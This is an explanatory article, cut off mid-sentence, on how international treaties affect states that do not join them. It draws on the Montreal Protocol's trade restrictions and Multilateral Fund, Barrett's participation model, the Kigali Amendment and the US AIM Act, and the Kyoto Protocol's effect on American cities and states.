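# Can an international agreement shape national policy when major producer states do not join?

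## What a treaty can and cannot do to a state outside it

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, so a government that dislikes the terms can stay out. Governments have several times agreed to restrict a good, a weapon or a pollutant that comes mainly from states that stayed out. Some of those states later changed their own law or conduct to match the treaty, even though they had the most to give up and had promised nothing. Others carried on as before, and some worked to undo the agreement.

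A party is a state that has consented to a treaty's obligations, and every other state is a non-party. A signatory has signed the treaty but has not yet given its final consent by ratifying it. A producer state makes a large share of whatever the treaty regulates. A holdout is a non-party whose participation matters to the result. Spillover is a change in a non-party's policy, law or conduct that would not have happened without the treaty.

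### The legal position of non-parties

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party, or "third State", without its consent. The United States never ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, as Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz (2016) note in *State power and diffusion processes in the ratification of global environmental treaties*, so it owes the parties no duties under that convention. Under Article 35, a treaty can create such an obligation only if the parties intend it to and the non-party accepts the obligation expressly and in writing.

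Article 38 allows a treaty rule to become binding on non-parties as customary international law, the body of rules that arises from what states generally do and accept as law. For example, LegaCarta's database entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as a codification of binding custom, so a state that never joined it must still follow the customary rules it contains. It is harder for a treaty without the main producers to bind non-parties this way. The International Court of Justice held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 that the practice behind a new custom should include that of the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and producer states plainly belong to that group.

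Article 18 places a lighter duty on a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it: to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For example, a government that signed a treaty to protect a wetland and then drained the wetland before ratifying would breach this duty. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

The law also gives holdouts some leverage over whether a treaty starts. Article 24 lets the negotiating states decide when their treaty takes effect, and many treaties have a minimum participation clause, which requires a certain number of states, or states with enough combined weight, to join first. If the clause sets a required share of production or emissions, a few large producers or emitters can keep the treaty from taking effect by staying out.

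### Routes to a non-party

Article 34 stops the parties to a treaty from imposing duties on a state that has not joined. It does not require them to keep trading with that state or to approve of its conduct, and it does not affect what people there choose to copy. A treaty therefore influences non-parties mostly through five routes that do not need their consent.

- A non-party trade rule is a treaty clause that limits what parties may buy from or sell to non-parties. If the parties agree to buy a chemical only from one another, a producer outside loses those customers at a stroke.
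- Market access can have a similar effect without any such clause, because producers must meet the rules of the places where they sell. An exporter in a non-party may find one production line cheaper than two, and then make all its goods to the parties' standard. Having paid for the change, it may also want its domestic rivals to face the same rule.
- Control of inputs matters where the parties hold a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that producers cannot soon replace. The parties can refuse to supply it or attach conditions to its sale.
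- Reputation and norms work on governments that care how others see them. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, whether or not it is legally binding, and the political scientist Adam Bower has argued that treaties can establish one even without the great powers.
- Domestic actors can adopt a treaty's rules on their own account. A legislature may copy them into a statute, a province may apply them within its borders, and a firm may write them into its contracts.

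Courts are also among these domestic actors, but how far they can use a treaty their state has not ratified depends on the national constitution. South Africa's constitution requires judges to prefer any reasonable reading of a statute that is consistent with international law, and does not mention ratification. Colombia's requires judges to interpret constitutional rights in light of the human rights treaties that Colombia has ratified, which gives them much less basis for using an unratified treaty.

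Solingen and Börzel (2014), in *The Politics of International Diffusion*, give a longer list of mechanisms by which policies spread between countries, including learning, emulation, persuasion, coercion, competition, shaming and bargaining. They argue that a policy spreads when political agents with something to gain promote it, and stops where other agents block it. In one of the studies they introduce, China's leaders wanted universities to adopt Western academic norms in order to attract scientists back from abroad, but locally educated academics and people who had returned earlier prevented the norms from spreading widely. Support from national leaders was not enough, and there is no reason to expect a foreign treaty to meet less resistance.

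### Leakage, counter-pressure and the holdout's choice

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties, which offsets what the agreement achieves. If the parties cut their output of a substance by 100 tonnes and factories in a non-party then make 60 tonnes more, world output falls by only 40 tonnes, and the non-party has gained an industry. Leakage depends largely on what the parties restrict. If they limit only their own production, customers turn to suppliers outside. Limiting what they buy as well leaves those suppliers with fewer customers.

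Counter-pressure is action by the holdout against the agreement or its members, such as threatening tariffs, withholding aid, offering rival rules or encouraging parties to leave. Trade negotiations in the Americas provide an example, though not one involving a treaty with a holdout. Solingen and Börzel recount that Brazil led the opposition that derailed a free trade area for the whole continent, and took on the burden of building a competing bloc around its neighbours.

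All this reduces to a simple condition. Let *G* stand for what a holdout gains by staying out, which is the cost of compliance it avoids plus any business that leakage brings it. Let *L* stand for what it loses by staying out, in sales, inputs, standing abroad and support at home. The holdout changes course when

*L* > *G*.

Leakage raises *G*. Successful counter-pressure lowers *L*, because parties that fear retaliation stop enforcing the rules that hurt the holdout. The economist Scott Barrett's formal model of treaty participation is based on a similar comparison. The condition simplifies real politics, since the exporters who suffer *L* are seldom the people who enjoy *G*, and a government may listen to one group far more than the other.

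The same calculation appears in research on states that break treaties they have joined. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. The treaty therefore holds only if a cheater loses at least as much from the penalty as it gains from the violation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

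The model does not apply directly to a state that never joined, because that state has violated nothing, but the underlying logic does seem to apply. The more a treaty would require of a producer, the more the producer gains by staying out, and the stronger the outside pressure must be to change its policy. Light pressure may be enough to get a producer to adopt a labelling rule but far too weak to get it to adopt a ban.

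### The selection objection

A non-party may behave as a treaty requires for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A long dispute about treaty members shows why compliance can be poor evidence of a treaty's influence. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, reported that states generally comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make. They compared the finding to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it plays Haydn instead of something harder, such as Mahler. Governments seldom spend years negotiating terms that they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may mean only that the terms were easy.

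One way to judge a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far its terms move states away from what they would otherwise have done. Depth is especially important when the producers have not joined, because a country that makes none of a restricted good usually gives up little by banning its manufacture. A treaty can therefore have many parties and still have changed hardly anything.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, put the objection to a statistical test. She used Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a member promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as imports. States can belong to the Fund without accepting this article, which makes it possible to compare those that have promised with those that have not. Her data cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted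 payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 percent. For the rest the figure was 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent.

That gap is weak evidence of a treaty effect, because many states removed their restrictions before they accepted the article. Among states that eventually accepted it, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before acceptance. During those years, their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already accepted. This is partly because the Fund generally urged members to accept the article once they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. After correcting for motives that can't be measured directly, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, she concluded that accepting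 the article did little by itself to constrain states.

Beth Simmons, whose earlier work had put the effect of Article VIII at up to 27 percentage points, disagreed. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) pointed out that von Stein's corrected estimate was still 13 points. They argued that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and constrain willing ones. The treaty may even cause good behaviour before a state joins, if a government that plans to join wants to be sure it can keep its word. They also criticised the statistics. When they held von Stein's other modelling choices fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect from 13.7 to 9.8 points for countries in the first year after their last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 points for those in the second. The margin of error for the last estimate includes zero.

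The exchange did not settle how much Article VIII constrains anyone, but both sides accept that selection is a real problem. The Fund could discourage unready states from accepting the article but could not make ready ones accept it, so some states outside probably behaved like members for reasons of their own. Von Stein suggests this more than she shows it, because the evidence for selection was statistically weaker among the outsiders than among the signatories. Still, a non-party whose conduct matches a treaty may be acting for such reasons.

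### What ratification studies find about powerful states

Yamagata and colleagues studied whether one state's ratification makes another's more likely, using data on 166 countries and eight global environmental treaties from 1981 to 2008. Up to 1990, if the United States or the Soviet Union had already ratified a treaty, the odds that another country would ratify it in a given year were four to five times as high. This was true of both strong and weak countries, as measured by a standard index of national capabilities.

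The two groups began to behave differently after 1990. Weaker countries still followed the United States or Russia, and they also copied neighbours, diplomatic partners and countries with a similar income, religion or language. Powerful countries were not influenced by what the United States, Russia or their own neighbours had ratified, and they were less likely to ratify a treaty when their economic peers or fellow members of international organisations had done so. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a powerful state worries less about its reputation as a cooperative partner, can bargain for what it needs, and has few comparable countries to learn from. If they are right, a treaty should have the least influence through reputation on the states whose absence matters most.

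A study of 198 environmental agreements between 1972 and 2000 offers more hopeful evidence. According to the Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019), a university summary of work by Skyler Cranmer and colleagues, one country's ratification encouraged others far more often than it discouraged them. It influenced rivals as well as friends. In the researchers' model, Russia had only a 40 percent probability of joining the 1992 United Nations climate convention had the United States not acted. But countries were less likely to ratify when others on their own continent had done so, perhaps because they could enjoy their neighbours' cleaner environment without paying for it.

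The two studies differ partly because most of the years from 1972 to 2000 fall before the break that Yamagata and colleagues found. They also report that the major powers other than the United States and Russia kept responding to one another after 1990. Neither study gives a coalition of smaller states much reason to hope that ratifying first will draw in a large producer, because the strongest influence in both begins with a superpower.

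A more basic limit is that both studies measure influence by counting ratifications. A state that rewrites its statutes to match a treaty but never ratifies it would appear in their data as uninfluenced, although this is the kind of case at issue here. Yamagata and colleagues add that their results do not generalise beyond their eight treaties. A treaty's influence on states outside it therefore has to be traced case by case.

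### A test for spillover

Tracing it means asking the same questions of every case.

1. What did the non-party change? It may have changed its words, its policy, its statutes or its conduct, meaning what its factories, ships or armed forces actually do. A minister can take back a speech in an afternoon, while repealing a statute usually takes a vote. A change in conduct without any change in law is still spillover, though an easier kind to reverse.

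2. What would it have done anyway? Nobody can observe this, and Downs and colleagues offer two rough substitutes: the position when states signed the agreement, or a projection of the trend from the years before. Either can mislead if a new technology or a change of government arrived at the same time. It helps if the change came through an identifiable route, for instance if exporters asked for a new rule after losing customers in the parties' markets.

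3. Did the change survive when it became costly? In von Stein's data, states were least likely to restrict payments in the very year they accepted Article VIII, and about two years later the share with restrictions had risen somewhat. Simmons and Hopkins expect a government that has paid the political price of ratification to try harder than others to keep its word under strain. A non-party has paid no such price and can often drop a practice by executive decision, so its behaviour in a war, a recession or a trade dispute is better evidence than its behaviour in quiet years.

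## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions against non-parties

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants, aerosol propellants and cleaning fluids, and halons, used to put out fires. Emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, so factories in countries that had not joined could have undone the parties' cuts. The negotiators therefore included a rule restricting trade with these non-parties.

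Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the Protocol is the usual example of a trade rule that worked. However, most of the states it drew in made and used fairly small amounts of the chemicals, and rich countries paid many of them to comply.

### The first terms and the minimum participation clause

The original Protocol required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze three halons. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (OECD, 1997) explains that consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a party could not meet its target by closing its factories and buying the chemicals abroad. Later meetings added more substances and moved the developed countries' deadline for ending CFC production and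 use to the end of 1995, except for a few essential uses.

Under the minimum participation clause, *Article 16* in the text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the clause allowed.

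The two-thirds condition gave the largest consumers great influence over whether the protocol took effect. According to the OECD, the United States consumed 364,000 tonnes in 1986 and the European Community 343,000, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. The twenty consumers in the OECD's table used about 1.15 million tonnes in total. If either the United States or the Community had stayed out, nearly all the other large consumers would have had to ratify to meet the condition.

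The United States was a willing participant. It had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and proposed international controls. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. In his statement on ratifying the treaty, President Ronald Reagan said that the Senate had approved it unanimously (quoted in Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

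### Article 4, step by step

The trade rule is in UNEP's *Article 4*. It covered the chemicals first and then, in stages, the goods that depended on them.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule agreed in 1987 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Parties ban them within a year of the treaty taking effect | The ban began in January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Developing-country parties stop them from 1993 | An amendment of 1990 extended the ban to all parties |
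| Imports of products containing the chemicals | Parties list the products within three years, then ban them | A list of six product groups took effect in May 1992, with bans due within a year |
| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Parties decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | In 1993 the parties decided that it was not |
| Technology and finance for making the chemicals | Parties discourage technology exports and give no new subsidies or aid | The rule remains, and now covers more substances |

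The six listed groups included refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. Goods made with the chemicals but not containing them were a much larger category, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The OECD reports that expert advisers to the parties found no way to police trade in these goods at reasonable cost. For instance, CFCs used to clean a circuit board leave no detectable trace.

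An accounting rule also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when it calculated its own consumption, so every tonne sold to a non-party used up part of the exporting country's allowance at home.

Paragraph 8 allows parties to trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls and it has submitted data to prove this. A government could therefore keep its trade by cutting its emissions without ratifying. In the amended text that UNEP publishes, paragraph 9 adds that a state counts as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted, so a state that joined only the original treaty can still face a trade ban on chemicals that the parties add later.

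These rules made staying outside the treaty unattractive. A developing country that joined could phase out CFCs over many years, while one that stayed out would lose its foreign supply at once and might lose export markets too.

### How the outsiders responded

South Korea had good reason to stay out of the protocol. According to the OECD, its domestic production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 percent of consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. A ban on selling it CFCs would then have done little lasting harm.

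The threat to Korea's other exports was more serious. In 1989 Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, mainly to countries in the treaty, and electronics factories commonly used CFCs as solvents. By comparison, American companies sold about $500 million worth of CFCs a year in the United States, which used a third of the world's supply. Korea joined in February 1992, partly in response to a possible ban on goods made with CFCs. The parties had not yet decided whether to impose the ban, and they dropped the idea the following year.

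The trade rule put less pressure on China and India, which had more to gain by delaying. Together they had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, few of whom yet owned a refrigerator. Both governments said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra costs that developing parties incur by complying. The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

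Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It still adopted the Protocol's controls through its own regulations, and ended the production and import of CFCs at the start of 1996, in line with the timetable for developed countries. As a non-party, it was not eligible for money from the Fund. Like South Korea, it depended heavily on electronics exports, so fear of the trade rule is the most plausible reason for its choice. Its government may also have wanted credit for cooperating with a system that excluded it.

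The dates fit the idea that the trade threat mattered. The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties began in 1990, when South Korea, China and India were all still outside the protocol. But the measures most likely to hurt them, the export ban and the ban on listed products, were due only in 1993, and all three joined before then. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough, which is slightly overstated given the 1990 import ban.

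Some countries that joined the Protocol did not immediately cut their consumption. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 15 percent in South Korea, nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India. The Protocol allowed this because developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC consumption until 1999 or end it until 2010. By joining, these governments first gave up the freedom to build a permanent industry around these chemicals.

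### The trade rule or the money?

Governments had known about the trade rule since 1987, but very few developing countries other than Mexico joined before the London meeting. Membership grew quickly afterwards, which suggests that the rule alone was not enough for most of them. But the same meeting also extended the export ban to developed countries, so outsiders faced a stronger threat and a better offer at the same time.

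The two causes are easier to separate in individual cases than in the overall trend. The Fund was probably the deciding factor for China and India, which had made funding a condition of joining. It explains much less about South Korea, where the first estimates of the cost of adapting far exceeded the help the Fund was likely to give, and it explains nothing about Taiwan.

The OECD concludes that nobody can measure the effects of the trade restrictions and the Fund separately, but suggests that the Fund first brought in the two largest developing countries, which then left non-parties with so small a market that almost every other country did better by joining. Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that it would be unfair to punish countries simply for staying out when they do not care enough about a problem to pay for solving it. Paying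 their costs makes the threat of trade restrictions easier to defend.

The selection objection also applies here, because some countries would have abandoned CFCs without any pressure. Substitutes arrived faster and cost less than industry had predicted. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned how it made electronic goods and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. Multinational companies were also telling their suppliers and customers that the old chemicals would not stay in use. Cheap substitutes cannot easily explain South Korea's decision, though, because its government expected the change to be expensive at the time.

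### Barrett's participation model

The OECD's account implies that a treaty with a trade rule has a tipping point, a number of members beyond which the remaining states want to join. Barrett (1997) had modelled this formally in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* and found that a credible threat of trade sanctions can bring every state into a treaty, provided that a minimum participation clause coordinates their decisions. A simplified version of his model with invented numbers shows why.

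Suppose there are ten equal states, and each state that cuts its emissions gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 at a cost to itself of 4. A state that joins the treaty and cuts is then 3 worse off than if it stayed out, whatever the others do. If all ten cut, each would gain 10 − 4 = 6, but each would gain 9 by leaving the cuts to the other nine, so no state cuts.

Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading, and that every lost trading partner costs a state 1. Let *k* be the number of the other nine states that have joined. A state that joins receives *k* + 1 in benefits, pays 4, and loses trade with the 9 − *k* states still outside:

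(*k* + 1) − 4 − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 12.

A state that stays out receives *k* in benefits but loses *k* in trade with members, leaving it with 0. It therefore does better by joining only when 2*k* − 12 is greater than 0, which means more than six other states have joined.

| Others that have joined | Join, no trade rule | Stay out, no trade rule | Join, trade rule | Stay out, trade rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
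| 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The trade rule makes joining worse for the first states, because they lose most of their trade. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which no state joins and one in which every state does. A minimum participation clause can steer states to the second, better outcome. If the treaty and its trade rule take effect only after seven states have ratified, the first few risk nothing by ratifying early. Once seven have joined, each of the other three gains 2 by joining rather than staying out, and more as the others join.

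The result also depends on how much trade is at stake. If *N* is the number of states, *c* the net cost of cutting and *t* the loss per trading partner, joining pays when

*k* > (*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*t*).

With ten states and a net cost of 3, the threshold is six if a state loses 1 for each trading partner it is cut off from. If it loses only a third as much, the threshold rises to nine, and joining never pays, however many others join. This is why a ban on trade in CFCs alone put less pressure on states to join than a possible ban on electronics.

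A threat to cut off trade also has to be credible, since carrying it out hurts both sides. Barrett argues that leakage made the threat credible, because parties that wanted to protect their own cuts had a reason to carry it out. He also thought that the bans plainly breached the world trade rules against discrimination, although no government had brought a complaint. The OECD was more cautious, noting that those rules contain general exceptions that might cover the bans.

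Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on coordination. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, had groups of players vote on whether to link trade to a shared public good. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, while under the other, the link took effect only if votes reached the tipping point. Groups used the link more often under the first rule, but coordinated more successfully and did better overall under the second. The paper also cites Ulrich Wagner's finding that early adoption of the Montreal Protocol by some countries caused others to adopt it.

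### What changes when one state is much larger

An example with ten equal states does not represent an industry with one dominant producer well. Suppose instead that one of the ten is large. Its cut gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 5 but costs it 20, so it has a net loss of 15. Each small state would lose 6 if it stopped trading with the large state, while the large state would lose only 1 for each small state that stopped trading with it. Everything else stays the same.

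If all nine small states join, the large state loses 9 in trade by staying out but would lose 15 by joining, so it stays out. Each small state then gains 9 from the cuts, pays 4 and loses 6 in trade with the large state, for a net loss of 1. It would get 0 by leaving the treaty, so the small states start to drop out and the agreement collapses.

The same rule works much better if the large state is a member from the start. A small state then gains by joining once just three of the other eight small states have joined, because it would lose its most valuable trading partner by staying out.

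Payments can help when trade restrictions are not enough to persuade a state to join. Once all nine small states have joined, a total payment of just over 6 would be enough to bring in the large one. Each small state would pay less than 1 and gain 11 from the large state's cut and the renewed trade. The Multilateral Fund also used payments to encourage participation, but there rich countries paid poorer ones.

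Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, used a fuller model with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the environmental damage they suffer. They found that a trade embargo against outsiders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how unequal the groups are.

The Montreal Protocol never had to deal with a large producer that stayed outside. The United States and the European producers were inside from the start, and their markets made exclusion costly. By 1997 only 24 states remained outside, with a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or consumer. The Protocol therefore shows that large producers can use trade to bring in smaller ones, but it offers no example of smaller states doing the same to a large producer.

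Russia is a partial exception. It inherited the Soviet Union's membership and a large chemical industry, and by 1996 it was breaking the phase-out schedule. Barrett writes that the parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade in response, and that the threat worked. But Russia was already a party, its economy was in deep trouble, and it was eligible for international aid to close its plants.

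### The Kigali Amendment and the American HFC law

The Montreal system came closest to having a major producer outside it with its controls on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett had suggested in 2008 that an agreement modelled on Montreal might control them better than the existing climate treaty. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties amended the Montreal Protocol itself to control HFCs.

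The Kigali Amendment requires most developed countries to reduce their production and consumption of HFCs in steps, to 15 percent of a baseline by 2036. It took effect in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. It also adds HFCs to Article 4, so parties must stop trading them with states that have not accepted the controls. The negotiators delayed this trade ban until 1 January 2033, on condition that at least 70 parties had ratified by then.

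The United States helped negotiate the amendment under President Barack Obama, but the first Trump administration did not send it to the Senate. The country was therefore a party to the Montreal Protocol but a non-party for HFCs. Congress still passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, or AIM Act, in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut HFC production and consumption to 15 percent of a baseline by 2036, in the same steps as the amendment. The Senate consented to ratification in September 2022, almost two years after the act became law, by 69 votes to 27.

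The future trade rule was probably one of several causes. In 2020 the ban was still twelve years away and could not have hurt anyone's sales, but it could affect a company planning a chemical plant that would run for several decades. The AIM Act contains a similar rule, which bars American companies from exporting HFCs after 1 January 2033 to countries that lack comparable controls. Congress evidently had the amendment's timetable in mind. Matching domestic law would also have helped the United States claim the exemption for non-parties in full compliance if the Senate had never consented to the amendment.

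Export markets gave companies a more immediate reason to support the law. As other countries phased down HFCs, demand there would shift to equipment using newer refrigerants, whether or not the United States ratified. A manufacturer that wanted to sell air conditioners abroad had to redesign them, and a domestic phase-down would give it a home market for the same designs.

This helps explain why the industry lobbied for the law. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerant business, had invested heavily in patented substitutes, and equipment manufacturers wanted a predictable timetable. A 2018 study for two industry associations projected that ratification would create 33,000 additional manufacturing jobs by 2027. The sponsors had an interest in that number, but it gave senators who cared little about the climate an economic reason to vote for the bill. The lobbying's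 effect is hard to separate from the treaty's, because the substitutes were worth more once the rest of the world had promised to buy them.

The United States might have limited HFCs without the Kigali Amendment. In 2015, a year before the amendment, the EPA tried to end several uses of HFCs under existing law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not force companies that had already switched to HFCs to replace them. California and other states then began writing their own restrictions, and companies preferred one national schedule to many local ones, so some kind of federal law was likely. The amendment's influence is clearest in the schedule that Congress chose, although American negotiators had helped write that schedule.

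The United States could have stayed out, but it was unusually willing to join. The gain from staying out, *G*, was small or even negative for the most important American companies because they already owned the substitutes for CFCs. A government whose leading producers had no substitute to sell would have faced much stronger opposition at home.

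## The Kyoto Protocol: an emissions treaty without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol is a 1997 treaty in which industrialised countries accepted limits on carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases for the years 2008 to 2012. It builds on the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set general aims but no binding limits. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the protocol but never ratified it.

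Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not ban trade with non-parties, and American companies did not own a cheap substitute for coal and oil, as some did for CFCs. The United States therefore avoided a large cost by staying out and lost little. No federal law followed, but many American cities and some states adopted parts of the treaty.

### How the United States stayed out

In 1995 the parties to the climate convention agreed that the next round of limits would apply only to industrialised countries (Annex I parties). The U.S. Senate rejected that plan in July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto meeting, by passing *S. Res. 98* (1997), the Byrd-Hagel resolution, by 95 votes to 0. The resolution advised against signing any agreement that limited Annex I emissions without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American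 economy. It had no legal force, but the United States needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

In July 1997 the Senate resolved that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol failed the first condition, because it set no limits for China, India or any other developing country. Its target for the United States was 7 percent below 1990 emissions. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed it, for the same two reasons as the Senate.

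Cost estimates help explain the unanimous vote. Cass Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols cites one projection that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Such projections depend heavily on their assumptions, but no plausible assumptions would make Kyoto as good a bargain for the country as Montreal had been.

### What the participation clause did

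According to United Nations treaty records, Kyoto's minimum participation clause required at least 55 ratifications, including by Annex I parties responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The official text of the *Kyoto Protocol* came with a table of emissions for this purpose. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of the total, Russia for 17.4 percent, Japan for 8.5 percent and Australia for 2.1 percent.

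The United States could not block the treaty alone, but its absence gave other countries a veto. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by Annex I parties that accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The remaining parties accounted for 63.9 percent, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. When Australia also refused to ratify, Japan gained a veto too, because without Australia's 2.1 percent and Japan's 8.5 percent, the total would fall to 53.3 percent.

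Both countries used this position. At meetings in 2001, the other parties let them count more of the carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets, and Russia's allowance rose from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union (EU) agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would move faster on Kyoto. Ratifying required little of Russia, because its limit was its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then as Soviet industry collapsed.

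Russia ratified the protocol on 18 November 2004, noting in a declaration that it could take effect only with Russia's ratification. The treaty came into force on 16 February 2005.

Reaching Kyoto's ratification threshold triggered only the duty to cut emissions, whereas reaching the Montreal Protocol's had also triggered the trade rule. Countries therefore had a reason to withhold ratification of Kyoto and ask for concessions.

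### American cities and states

The U.S. Mayors Climate Protection Agreement borrowed most clearly from Kyoto. Greg Nickels, the mayor of Seattle, launched it on the day the protocol took effect and set out to recruit 141 cities because 141 countries had ratified the protocol. The mayors who signed promised to try to meet or beat the Kyoto target in their own communities, and urged the federal government to cut national emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels by 2012. More than 1,000 mayors eventually signed.

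The agreement had no penalties and no common system for measuring emissions, so nobody can say what it achieved overall. Many of the measures it listed, such as better public transport and efficient street lighting, also saved money or eased traffic, and some cities would have adopted them anyway. National emissions in 2012 were about 5 percent above their 1990 level, although they had fallen since 2007 with the recession and the switch from coal to cheap gas.

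The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) had more force, but Kyoto influenced it less. Under this programme, northeastern states cap carbon dioxide from power plants and sell a limited number of permits, which the plants can trade. George Pataki, the Republican governor of New York, proposed it in 2003, seven states agreed on it in December 2005, and the cap took effect in 2009. The original rules allowed plants to use credits issued under Kyoto if permit prices rose far enough, though prices never rose that far.

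Domestic experience explains most of the design. The United States had used tradable permits to reduce acid rain since the 1990s, and the northeastern states had a similar market for the pollutants that cause smog. American negotiators had pressed for emissions trading at Kyoto, so the idea came to the treaty from the United States. The northeastern states also burned relatively little coal, which made a cap on power plants cheaper for them than for much of the country.

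The economists Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated that power-sector emissions in the RGGI states would have been 24 percent higher without the programme, after allowing for the recession and cheap gas. Maniloff and Harrison Fell later found leakage, with gas plants in neighbouring states generating more electricity as coal plants inside the region generated less.

California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006, known as AB 32, required emissions across the state's economy to return to their 1990 level by 2020. The act used the same baseline year as Kyoto and listed the same six gases, but its target was weaker than the American target at Kyoto and was due eight years later. California had regulated air pollution more strictly than the federal government since the 1960s and had passed a law on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, so it might well have acted without a treaty. In 2010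 its voters rejected a proposal to suspend AB 32 until unemployment fell.

California's emissions fell below their 1990 level in 2016, four years early. All the state's policies together contributed to the drop, along with a deep recession and falling solar power prices. The permit market, which opened in 2013, probably accounts for only a small part, since permit prices stayed near the legal minimum for most of its early years. To limit leakage, the market also covers emissions from imported electricity.

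California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in January 2014, so that companies in either place could use permits from both. Canada had left Kyoto by then, so neither government was in a country bound by the treaty. In 2019 the first Trump administration sued, arguing that a state had no power to make such an agreement with a foreign province. A federal court ruled for California in 2020.

The treaty therefore supplied targets, a list of gases and a date to organise around, while the political will came mostly from within the states. Several sponsors said they were acting because the federal government would not, so some of these programmes might never have existed if the United States had ratified the treaty.

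### Did emissions move to countries without limits?

The Senate had feared that industry would move to countries without limits. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tested whether this happened by comparing a country's own emissions with its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what its people consume and invest in. If *E* stands for domestic emissions and *M* for the emissions embodied in imports minus those in exports, the footprint is

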